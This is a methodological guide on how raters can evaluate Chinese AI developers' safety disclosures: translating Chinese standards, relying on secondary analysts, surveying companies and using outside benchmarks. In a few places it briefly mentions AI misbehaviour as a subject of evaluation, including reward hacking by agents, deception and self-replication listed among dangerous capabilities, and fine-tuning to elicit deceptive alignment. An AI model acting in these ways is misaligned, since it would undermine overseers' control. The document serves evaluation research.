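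The 2024 and 2025 versions of the Governance Framework were each released in Chinese with a full official English translation. Sheehan and Singer take the translation as one sign that the issuers had foreign readers in mind, but conclude that the Framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Chinese companies will presumably follow the Chinese text, so raters should code from that text. The English is still worth keeping as evidence of what the issuers told foreign readers.

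If a company publishes in both Chinese and English and only the English version of a model card contains a safety claim, the claim counts as disclosure, but the rater should note that Chinese users did not receive it.

### The two texts that FLI lists twice

The Future of Life Institute lists both the "Generative Artificial Intelligence Interim Measures (2023)" and the "Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023)" as binding national rules. Its list of policy documents includes both the "New Generation AI Ethics Specifications (2021)" and the "Ethical Norms for New Generation AI". It gives no Chinese titles for any of them.

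Both titles in the first pair refer to the same text, 生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法. The title's words mean generative AI (生成式人工智能), services (服务), management (管理), interim (暂行) and measures (办法). FLI's first English title leaves out "services" and "management". The April 2023 draft can't be the second text, because its Chinese title lacked the word for "interim". CSET uses another English title for the same rules, with "Administration" in place of "Management".

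The second pair is also one text, 新一代人工智能伦理规范. The title means "new generation AI ethics" followed by 规范, which can mean either "norms" or "specifications". China also issued governance principles for new-generation AI in 2019, but their title uses 治理原则 (governance principles).

FLI doesn't explain how the duplicates arose. The most likely explanation is that its staff combined English-language sources whose translators had chosen different titles. Software that removes duplicates by comparing English titles would keep both, and so would an editor who couldn't check the Chinese.

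These duplicates probably changed no grades, because they are only background information. Duplicates in a company's own column could do more damage, since one policy with two English titles would look like two pieces of evidence. Careless merging could also lose a document, because the 2024 and 2025 requirements have almost the same English title.

A rater can avoid both errors by listing every document under its Chinese title, issuer and date, along with all known English titles. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, does part of this by recording a second English name.

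Company names have the same problem. The drafting list of the 2024 requirements includes 上海稀宇科技有限公司, the company behind MiniMax, which CSET translated as "Shanghai Glow-AI Technology". CSET's 2026 translation of the next version lists "Shanghai MiniMax Technology". A rater who searched both translations for "MiniMax" would wrongly conclude that the company helped draft only the later version. DeepSeek, by contrast, appears only in the later list, under a long corporate name that includes "DeepSeek". Its listing partly confirms FLI's remark that the company has contributed to standards, although this standard is mostly about content risks.

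Even careful translations contain mistakes. In the 2024 edition, the Chinese phrase that CSET prints beside "corpus safety" begins with 预料, which means "expect", instead of 语料, "corpus". Anyone who copied it into a search engine would find little. Translations can also arrive late. CSET dated its translation of the 2025 standard 28 May 2026, almost seven months after the standard took effect and six days before FLI stopped collecting evidence. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* includes a government guideline on AI standards from July 2024 that was not translated until October 2025.

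### What studies measure about machine translation

Machine translation lets a small team search far more Chinese material than it could read. The studies below suggest that its errors on legal and policy texts involve terminology and conditions, which grades often depend on.

Models have become better at translating terminology. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) measured how often models produced the expected English term when they translated Chinese sentences from a 2023 competition. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had an advantage when translating into English from Chinese but not from German. However, the sentences were general text, not legal text.

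Legal terms are harder to translate. *TransLaw* (2025) tested 13 models on translating Hong Kong court judgments from English into Chinese, the opposite of the direction a rater needs. Professional legal translators evaluated the results. A system of several cooperating models did better than GPT-4o but worse than human experts on complex terminology. *Building from Scratch* (2025), which mapped legal terms between Chinese, Japanese and English, found three kinds of model error: misjudging where a term begins or ends, choosing a meaning that doesn't fit the context, and inventing terms.

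*TW-LegalBench* (2026) shows how wording changes in translation can affect a model's later answers. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate multiple-choice questions on Taiwanese law into English and Simplified Chinese, then tested GPT-4o on them. In Simplified Chinese, Claude tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones. GPT-4o then did better on the Estate and Gift Tax Act but markedly worse on income tax and land rules whose specialised terms have no simple equivalent. The English versions helped with laws that borrow from American ones. The study measured answers to questions, not translation quality, but a rater who asks a model to translate a filing rule and then code it similarly risks carrying translation errors into the coding.

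Language models can also mishandle sentence structure. *Differentiating DeepSeek AI-generated translations from NMT translations and human translations*, a study of Chinese government white papers, cites earlier research in which language models struggled to use conditional clauses and stacked relative clauses consistently in legal translation. Such clauses often determine who has a duty. For example, the filing rules apply only to services that could influence the public, and a translation that dropped this limit would make the rules appear to cover every model.

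Automatic scores may miss errors such as writing "licence" in place of "filing". *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) compared the meaning and sentiment of translations by Google Translate, GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, using texts that included novels. This error would probably lower a translation's score very little on either measure.

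None of these studies tested translations of Chinese AI companies' safety disclosures, and newer models probably translate better than GPT-4o. A rater can run a small check by having two models translate 20 passages that a Chinese reader has already coded, then counting how many codes would change if they were based on the translations.

Studies of text coding are more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding in 14 political science papers with 13 models, three trained doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and most disagreements were over texts that the humans also disagreed about. Crowd workers agreed with the students much less often.

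*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) used Chinese stories, not policy text. Agreement between the best model, R1, and human coders was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between humans. Letting R1 code first and a person check its work cut the time by about 65%. A smaller Qwen model reached only moderate agreement.

The specificity of the question also matters. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), annotators who worked with model output had an agreement score of 0.89 on the country of an event but seldom agreed on its exact location. A model should be fairly reliable at finding issuers, dates and model names for a rater, but less reliable at deciding whether a vague sentence is a specific result or a general claim.

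### A procedure with two readers

The following steps use machines to find passages and people to judge them:

1. Save the Chinese original under its Chinese title, and put a copy in a web archive.
2. Have two models from different developers mark every passage that might bear on an indicator. Neither should come from the company under assessment. Keep any passage that either model marks.
3. Have a reader of Chinese check a random sample of the rejected passages. If there is nothing relevant among 100 of them, the true share is probably below 3%.
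4. Have the same reader code each marked passage from the Chinese, using the glossary.
5. Have a second reader of Chinese code the passages without seeing the first reader's codes or the models' output.
6. Store the original sentence, the English translation and both codes in one row.
7. Send disputed terms to a specialist in Chinese law, and apply the answer to every company.

If the budget doesn't allow a second reader to code every passage, the second reader should code a random fifth of them and every passage that would change a grade.

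A row for Article 17 of the generative AI rules could look like this:

| Original | Translation | Rejected translation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 开展安全评估 | Carry out a safety or security assessment | Pass a government security assessment | Supports a duty to assess, not a claim of external testing |

### Measuring agreement between the readers

Two readers will agree on some passages by chance, as the two scorers in the White House study did on some marks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance.

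In this invented example, two readers have coded 50 passages as either "Specific result" or "General claim":

| | Second reader: specific | Second reader: general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: specific | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| First reader: general | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The readers agree on 12 + 28 = 40 of the 50 passages, or 80%. By chance, both would choose "specific" in 18/50 × 16/50 = 11.5% of cases and "general" in 32/50 × 34/50 = 43.5%, for a total of 55%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56, well below the 0.872 between human coders in the Mandarin study, although those coders had a different task. With only 50 passages, changing a single code moves kappa by about 0.04, so small differences in kappa are not very meaningful.

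The ten disagreements are more useful than the figure. If most of them involve a company's claim to have passed a 安全评估, the codebook needs a rule, for example that an assessment with no named assessor, method or score counts as a general claim. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that clearer codebooks reduce disagreement among people and among capable models. The readers should test the new rule on fresh passages, because they would remember the old ones. If they still disagree after asking the specialist, the grading sheet should give reviewers both readings and the Chinese sentence.

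## Relying on analysts who read the sources for you

Few raters can pay two readers of Chinese to review every document. Most of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from a small number of secondary analysts, who find Chinese documents and translate, summarise or interpret them. These analysts can save a rater weeks of work, but the rater also takes on their omissions and mistakes.

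### The main analysts

*AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Brian Tse's research group Concordia AI, probably follows the subject more closely than any other regular publication in English. It came out every two or three weeks in autumn 2026. Recent issues covered ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking by agents, and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3.

Concordia also writes a longer report, *State of AI Safety in China*, and released the 2026 edition in July with an interactive website. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had stopped collecting evidence about six weeks earlier, so its reviewers could not have used that edition. In the Spring 2024 edition, Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial share of them. Before using any edition to grade developers, a rater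 should note which developers it covers, when Concordia stopped collecting evidence, and which document supports each statement about a developer.

Scott Singer co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative. In a June 2025 piece on China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, Carnegie noted that little had been publicly reported on the body. CSET translates standards and policy documents. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese articles and reports about AI in his newsletter, ChinAI.

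### What they offer that a rater lacks

In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Ding translated a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. A rater searching in English would probably not have found the report. In one test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories of content.

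CAICT also evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the published results are anonymous, but a rater can infer from the totals that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high, since only four of the 15 did better than medium. A rater can't draw a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu from the totals.

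Analysts also know people whom a foreign rater would struggle to reach. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University both spoke at Concordia's forum in Shanghai in July 2026. A good analyst can also explain why a company wrote something, or which of two official documents matters more, which is hard to learn from a translation.

### Gaps in coverage

For its indicator on technical safety research, FLI used a list from AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website tracking how AI companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman had last updated the site in September 2025, and his list left out some of the companies that FLI rates. FLI added newer research and searched for the missing companies' papers itself. That was the right response, but it meant that reviewers compared lists from two different searches. If a company that FLI added has fewer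 papers, it may have published less, or FLI's search may have missed some.

Analysts can also leave out whole companies. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities", but FLI rates only three.

Analysts sometimes overlook evidence they are well placed to find. In 2025, Ding concluded that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed to deal largely with hallucinations. He later withdrew this conclusion because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. He also told readers that he had read only half of the 40-page report. Admissions like these make an analyst more useful because the rater knows what is left to read.

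Databases can be out of date. AGORA's entry for the May 2024 draft of the generative AI requirements from the Standardization Administration of China lists the draft as "not yet enacted" and summarises a copy from December 2024. But the cover of the final Chinese text, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) from SAMR, the national market regulator, gives an issue date of 25 April 2025. AGORA does include advice to check the official source for the current version.

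Sometimes analysts can't get the final text either. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* translates a draft standard. CSET says that China finalised the standard in April 2025 but that it had found no public copy of the full text. FLI lists the final standard in its summary of Chinese rules, so a rater who looked up its contents in CSET's translation would be reading draft requirements that may since have changed.

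Headlines are a poor guide to a newsletter's coverage. Concordia's headlines from May to October 2026 mention ByteDance, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM but not Alibaba or Qwen, even though FLI considers Alibaba Cloud relatively open about its models' misbehaviour. The newsletter may well discuss Alibaba in the text, but a rater who only skims the headlines would miss any such discussion.

### Several sources with one origin

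Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised a comprehensive AI safety report by a major state-affiliated think tank. According to Concordia, the think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority. It had also released new tests of coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank is probably CAICT, and the report is probably the one that Ding translated. If so, the two newsletters complement each other but aren't independent confirmation, because both analysts read the same document. A rater would also need to check whether the coding tests were those of July 2025 or a later round.

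A copied error can show that two translations share an origin. In AGORA's English copy of the 2024 generative AI requirements, from a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, a misplaced translator's note about Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan interrupts a sentence about deceptive and self-replicating AI. AGORA must have reused an existing translation, most likely CSET's, since AGORA is part of a CSET project. If so, a rater who checked CSET's translation against AGORA's would find any mistake repeated there and take the match as confirmation.

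The same experts also appear in many places. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Carnegie's website lists the report among its own research, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Singer and Munga (2026), so a search can return one document under two sets of authors. Reuters quotes Brian Tse, and China Media Project discusses Singer's reading of the Chinese industry pledge. If a rater finds similar opinions about Chinese developers across these sources, the agreement may come from just two organisations, Concordia and Carnegie.

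Ratings from different organizations can also rely on the same evidence. SaferAI gave FLI the indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain and access to the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, although FLI's reviewers did the scoring. Citing a low SaferAI rating to confirm a low FLI grade in this domain therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

A rater can catch such overlaps by recording an "origin" for each source, meaning the document, test or conversation the claim came from. Sources with the same origin count once. For DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluation, the origin would be the South China Morning Post's story.

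### Ties and viewpoints

Concordia co-wrote its risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops models itself. Concordia also runs its own tests on models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, and *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes them. Neither role makes its newsletter unreliable about what DeepSeek or Z.ai has published, but a rater should not rely on Concordia's opinion alone to judge the Shanghai framework or to decide whether a developer that adopts it deserves a higher grade.

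Reviewers can also have ties to the companies they grade. FLI says it chose its panel for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Yi Zeng, one of the seven reviewers, co-leads the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Its contributors include three people from Alibaba Cloud, two from MiniMax, and staff of Tencent and Baidu. FLI's reviewers had graded Alibaba Cloud in June.

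This tie looks weak. The report assesses how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI and doesn't grade companies. Its writing group includes no company employees, and FLI's profile of Zeng mentions that he co-chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee. But individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether he graded Alibaba Cloud differently from the other reviewers, or whether he graded it at all. FLI could reassure readers by publishing a short statement of each reviewer's ties to the companies.

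Western analysts need the same scrutiny. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI also contributed to the World Internet Conference report, so SaferAI has worked on the same project as Alibaba Cloud. SaferAI's views also influence FLI's index more directly than Concordia's do, because SaferAI's indicators determine what a good safety framework should contain. CNAS's *Red Lines* opens by calling advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". That is a legitimate subject for a think tank, but a CNAS finding that a Chinese developer lacks safeguards would support its main argument, so a rater should check the test behind the finding before using it.

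In its company survey, FLI asks developers, for each outside evaluator of a model, about financial ties, governance ties (such as a shared board member) and commercial dependency. A rater can put the same questions to Concordia, SaferAI, CNAS and the reviewers, and publish the answers.

Analysts often need ties to a company to get access to it. Company staff talk to analysts they know from standards work, conferences and joint projects, and an analyst who refused all such contact would have little to report beyond public documents. Excluding everyone with ties would leave a rater with people who know less, some of whom would have strong views on China anyway. It makes more sense to disclose the ties and check the claims they could affect.

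### Tracing a claim to its origin: the Shanghai draft standard

In its summary of Chinese rules on risk assessment, FLI tells reviewers that no binding national rule or standard explicitly covers frontier AI risks. It also describes a draft Shanghai standard on evaluating multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text. According to FLI, Article 5.8 of the draft lists dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, but the tests in Article 6.1.8 cover only cyber risks.

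FLI's source is a link to 安全内参 (Anquan Neican), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. The link ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it gives users, so somebody got it from ChatGPT. The tag doesn't show whether FLI's staff read the Chinese text, used machine translation or relied on a summary by ChatGPT. FLI's link to an English-language OECD report has the same tag, so the tag isn't evidence that FLI's staff had trouble with Chinese.

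The next step is to find out who issued the standard. Searching for the Chinese words for "multimodal", "large model" and "safety assessment" leads to 上海市市场监督管理局's *关于下达2024年度第二批上海市地方标准制修订项目计划的通知* (2024), a notice in which Shanghai's market regulator ordered work on 92 local standards. One of them is 多模态大模型安全评估指南, a guide to the safety assessment of multimodal large models. The notice is dated 24 June 2024 and sets a two-year deadline.

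The city, the subject and the status as a recommended standard all match FLI's description, so this is probably the project behind the draft. To be sure, a rater would have to check that Article 5.8 of the draft contains the list FLI describes.

The notice adds several facts that matter for grading:

- The drafters include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, MiniMax and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. None of the three Chinese companies that FLI rates is among them, so the draft is not evidence of what Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud does.
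- The project is a local standard for Shanghai, while Z.ai is in Beijing and the other two are in Zhejiang.
- The title calls the document a guide (指南). Chinese standards with this word in the title normally contain advice, but FLI writes that the draft "requires" detailed documentation of tests. A Chinese reader should check whether the drafters used 应 ("shall") or 宜 ("should").
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write both this draft and the risk framework with Concordia. If the two list similar dangers, that is not independent evidence of a wider Chinese consensus.

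The last question is whether the draft has been cancelled. In 上海市市场监督管理局's *关于终止《场地环境调查技术规范》等196项地方标准制修订项目计划的通知* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, the regulator cancelled 196 projects. The guide isn't on the list, although a guide to AI ethics reviews from the same 2024 plan is. By then the two-year deadline had passed, so the guide was either finished or late. A rater can find out which by searching Shanghai's standards for the title and a number beginning with DB31/T, the code for the city's recommended standards.

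### When an analyst's account can support a grade

If the original document is available, the rater should code from it and credit the analyst with finding it. An analyst's account has to stand on its own only when the original has disappeared, was never public or is out of the rater's reach. It can then support a grade if it passes all of these tests:

1. The analyst identifies the original, for example by its Chinese title, issuer and date.
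2. The analyst read the document or spoke to the source directly.
3. The claim concerns the company and model under assessment.
4. The analyst quotes or closely translates the words on which the grade depends.
5. The analyst has no tie to the company that could affect the claim, or somebody without such a tie has checked it.

A rater can use an account that fails any of them to decide what to search for, but should not change the grade until the search turns up better evidence.

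It helps when analysts separate facts from their own conclusions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* first lists official and technical responses to OpenClaw, an AI agent, and then gives Concordia's own view under the heading "Implications". CSET mixes the two a little more. In the introduction to its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard because competition among Chinese developers is fierce. The doubt is reasonable, but it is CSET's opinion and not part of the standard.

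The table applies the tests to some of the claims above and to one from Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an American nonprofit's account of China's main AI conference.

| Claim | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's translation of the 2025 generative AI standard | Can support an entry on what the standard contains | The Chinese text is public, so a reader can check the wording |
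| ChinAI: 6% of R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories | Can support a note on R1, but is only a lead for V4 | The report names the model, which is older than V4 |
| ChinAI: two of 15 models were high-risk | Lead | The models are anonymous |
| Concordia AI's headline on ByteDance's safety department | Lead | A headline does not show what the department does |
| Asia Society: Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation | Lead | The claim names no company |

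The Asia Society claim matches FLI's criticism that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek defer passively to regulators, but it describes Chinese developers in general. Some of the points made alongside it come from unnamed people, several of whom argued that American restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety testing. That argument also serves the labs' commercial interests. A rater could use the claim to write a question for each company, such as how many staff work on safety research that no regulator requires.

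Analysts are much better at showing that evidence exists than that it doesn't. If Concordia, Carnegie and ChinAI don't mention a test of whether DeepSeek V4 helps with biological weapons, that doesn't justify the code "Not found", because they may not have looked for one or may have found it too minor to report.

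## Asking the company, and testing its models

Published documents and secondary analysts provide almost nothing for the entry on DeepSeek V4 and biological risk. A rater who wants more can ask DeepSeek or, because it publishes its models' weights, have someone test V4. A company can describe practices nobody outside has seen, but outsiders often can't check what it says. Anyone with the weights can repeat a test, though it only measures how the model behaves.

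### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) emailed a survey to the companies in its index on 20 April 2026. FLI reports 35 questions in its method chapter, but the survey's four parts contain 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the company's own use of its models, and nine about safety practices and teams. Most are multiple choice. Companies could skip questions, and FLI asked them not to include confidential information because it would publish every answer.

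Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

FLI prints the survey in English and mentions no Chinese version. Z.ai replied in English. A Chinese version would cost little and would help safety and legal staff who don't work in English. But Mistral and xAI didn't answer either, so language can't fully explain the missing replies.

### What Z.ai disclosed

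On whistleblowing, Z.ai chose "No changes since last year", which let it skip the other 15 questions on the subject. Its "no" on outside testing let it skip five more. It therefore answered at most 14 questions, and these six answers matter most for its grades:

| Subject | Z.ai's answer | Related indicators | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | It commissioned none | Pre-deployment external safety testing | Which model Z.ai meant |
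| Whether it released the version that went through final safety evaluations | Yes | Dangerous-capability evaluations | What the evaluations covered |
| Technical safety teams | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller" | Technical AI safety research; Safety Frameworks | Whether anyone there studies severe risks |
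| Safety framework | None published yet | All four Safety Frameworks indicators | Whether a draft exists |
| Plan to keep AGI controllable and safe | It has one internally, but has not published it because the field is changing fast and much is uncertain | Existential safety strategy | What the plan says |
| Emergency response | It ticked all five measures on the list | Incident response; reporting to governments | Dates and results of the drills |

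Z.ai was the only company to say how many safety staff it has. FLI had asked about research teams in areas such as dangerous-capability evaluation and alignment, but the work Z.ai describes is product safety. The Safety Center is presumably the dedicated team for which reviewers gave Z.ai credit under Safety Frameworks. Z.ai's answer supports that credit, but not credit for research on severe risks.

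Z.ai's "no" on outside testing may not refer to GLM-5, the model on FLI's grading sheet. The survey asks about each company's most capable public model, but the list of models printed with the question gives GLM-4.6 for Z.ai. The list is probably left over from the previous edition, since it also names GPT-5 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google. OpenAI and Google made clear that their answers were about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Z.ai did not name a model. A rater who enters Z.ai's answer under GLM-5 should note that it may be about a different model.

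The answer is also hard to reconcile with the December 2025 edition, in which the Future of Life Institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. Z.ai may have stopped commissioning such tests, or it may have read the 2026 question narrowly, because the question covers only pre-release tests by testers with no financial or governance ties to the company. A follow-up email to Z.ai could settle which explanation is right.

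FLI's entry on GLM-5 and biological risk implies that Z.ai ran final safety evaluations but gives no details of them. The entry is presumably based on Z.ai's "yes" to the survey question about the released version. That question offers three answers: the company released the same version it had evaluated, changed it and documented the changes, or changed it without documenting them. All three assume that the company ran final safety evaluations, so a company that had run none could only skip the question or give a misleading answer. Adding the option "We ran no such evaluations" would fix this.

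### How far to trust an answer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the answers and its reviewers see them before grading, so companies have a reason to make their practices look good. As with Alibaba's admission about Qwen3.8, unflattering answers are therefore more credible than flattering ones. Z.ai's "no" on outside testing is fairly strong evidence, even without a document. Its claim to have a plan for controlling AGI is much weaker evidence. FLI reported in December that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, so the new answer suggests progress, but outsiders have no plan to read. The reviewers still gave Z.ai an F for Existential Safety, which is reasonable because the indicator measures whether companies publish their strategies.

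Z.ai's answers on emergency response are also hard to check. By ticking all five measures, it claimed that it:

- can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year;
- can quickly restrict a model's abilities, such as web browsing, and has tested this too;
- has held at least one full emergency drill in the past year;
- has a written plan with a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week;
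- has a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks.

Each item combines several claims, and Z.ai gave no dates or documents. A rater could ask for the date of the last drill and the name of the plan, which Z.ai could supply without revealing anything sensitive. A rater could also check the claims against real incidents. In the ZCode case in September, the time between the first complaint and Z.ai's decision to disable the feature would show how quickly it can act, although the fault was in a product, not a model.

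Three other answers in the survey appendix are probably Z.ai's, judging by their position in the table and by FLI's summary, which credits Z.ai with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation". According to these answers, the company:

- logs its staff's use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity;
- must notify a regulator if a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk;
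- fine-tuned its model for dangerous tasks in one area, deceptive alignment or autonomy, to see what it could do.

If the third answer is Z.ai's, FLI left relevant evidence out of its grading sheet. FLI marked GLM-5 "Not Mentioned" on elicitation, yet its definition of elicitation includes fine-tuning. The notification rule would be hard to assess anyway, because Z.ai has published no framework that sets such a threshold.

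### Companies that do not answer

Non-response bias arises when the companies that answer a survey differ from those that don't, so the answers misrepresent the whole group. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are all Chinese and under the same laws, but Z.ai's replies can't show what the other two do, because only Z.ai has been willing to describe its practices to FLI.

In the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, every company that answered the survey ranks above every company that didn't, though Z.ai is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. The five that replied average 1.83 and the other four 0.58. The same was true in December, when the institute received answers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai but not from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Those that replied then averaged 1.87 and the others 1.03.

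Two companies changed groups between the editions. Meta answered in 2026 and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Both changes fit the idea that answering raises a company's grade, but neither proves it, because Meta also published a long safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, and reviewers criticised xAI for harm its chatbot had caused. Z.ai's score fell even though it answered both times.

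Answering a rater's questions can raise a company's grade, because participation is an indicator and the answers supply evidence for other indicators. But Z.ai's candour did not help it in Risk Assessment, where FLI's reviewers gave it the same F as Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not answered. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a truthful "no" does not help the grade. A rater could reduce this problem by showing beside the grade which answers came from the company, so that readers can tell an admission from a failure to answer.

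A company may ignore a survey for reasons unrelated to its safety work. DeepSeek had released V4 by 23 April, so FLI's email probably arrived in the week of the launch. Some developers may also not want to answer FLI, because it campaigns against superintelligence and grades companies on whether they support its statement. FLI gives the date of the email but does not say whom it wrote to or whether it sent reminders. Before treating silence as a refusal, a rater should write to at least two addresses, send one reminder, and record the dates. Z.ai and Alibaba are listed companies, so a rater could also contact their investor relations offices.

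### Letting the company correct its entry

A right of reply lets the company see the draft entry about it and correct errors before publication. This takes the company less effort than a survey, because it only has to check what the rater has written. A company that ignored 34 questions might still reply to correct a mistake that makes it look bad.

FLI's survey appendix contains an error that OpenAI would probably have caught in such a check. In OpenAI's column, the answer on whether the company released the same version it had tested repeats Google's answer word for word and discusses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its grading sheet, FLI instead writes that OpenAI released the same version of GPT-5.5 that it had tested.

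For DeepSeek, the rater could send the draft entry on V4 in Chinese and English, with a link to every source and these questions:

1. Before releasing V4, did you test whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons?
2. If so, which version did you test, when, and who did the testing?
3. Did the evaluation of frontier risks that the South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 take place, and which models did it cover?
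4. Who at DeepSeek could have delayed the release?

The Chinese version should name the weapons instead of asking about 安全测试 ("safety" or "security" testing), because DeepSeek could truthfully say yes if it had tested only for banned content. The first question could read: V4发布前，贵公司是否测试过该模型能否帮助他人制造生物或化学武器？ The possible answers should list "no" and "we do not disclose this" separately, because they are different facts about a company.

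Three weeks is a reasonable deadline for companies to reply, if it is the same for all of them. The rater should correct factual errors, publish any reply in full next to the entry, and make the final decision on the grade. If DeepSeek disputes an entry without evidence, the rater can publish the objection and leave the entry unchanged.

### Interviews

Interviews suit questions about how people behave inside a company, such as whether staff feel free to object to a release. They can also mislead, as the Asia Society's report on the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai shows. Two of its authors came back with different impressions of AI safety in China.

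Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Society, wrote that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities and that the misuse of AI for weapons got little attention. His contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information. Paul Triolo, another fellow, saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference and described growing technical work on severe risks. Both may be right, because Triolo wrote mostly about research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Graylin about developers. A rater who interviewed only researchers at institutes might overestimate how much Z.ai or DeepSeek cares about these risks.

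People can also be sincere but uninformed. Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had put no pressure on them to stop publishing model weights. But in July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin offers three explanations without choosing between them: the labs did not know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction under discussion was narrower. An interviewer should therefore ask people about things they have seen themselves. A member of a safety team can say when the team last delayed a release, but is unlikely to know what a ministry is planning.

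Interviews can also produce claims that a rater can check elsewhere. Graylin writes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned but gives no source. If true, this would matter for FLI's indicator on company structure. China's public company register lists shareholders, so the rater should check it before recording the claim.

Outside testers are also worth interviewing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. According to Triolo, there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. The companies might still give it access voluntarily. If a company says it has done so, the laboratory can confirm or deny it, and matching accounts would be much stronger evidence than the company's word alone.

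Employees who talk to a foreign nonprofit may risk their jobs, so a rater should not publish details that could identify them. An anonymous account can guide further questions but should not change a grade unless a document or a second person with direct knowledge supports it. For each interview, the rater should record the date, the language, the person's role, and whether the person witnessed what they described.

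### Outside tests of Chinese models

The four benchmarks in the Current Harms domain of the Future of Life Institute's index come from outside organisations:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, measures robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour.
- HELM AIR, also from Stanford, tests models against risks drawn from government regulations and company policies.
- TrustLLM covers trustworthiness more broadly, including ethics and safety.
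- The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks cover misuse, appropriate refusals, honesty under pressure, ethical restraint, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) judged Alibaba Cloud "stronger than expected in terms of benchmark performance". In December 2025, FLI had given both Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek a D+ in this domain and advised them to improve their benchmark results. By July 2026, Alibaba Cloud had risen to a C- and DeepSeek had fallen to a D-. Both had published very little about safety, so their lack of documents did not reliably indicate how their models would behave.

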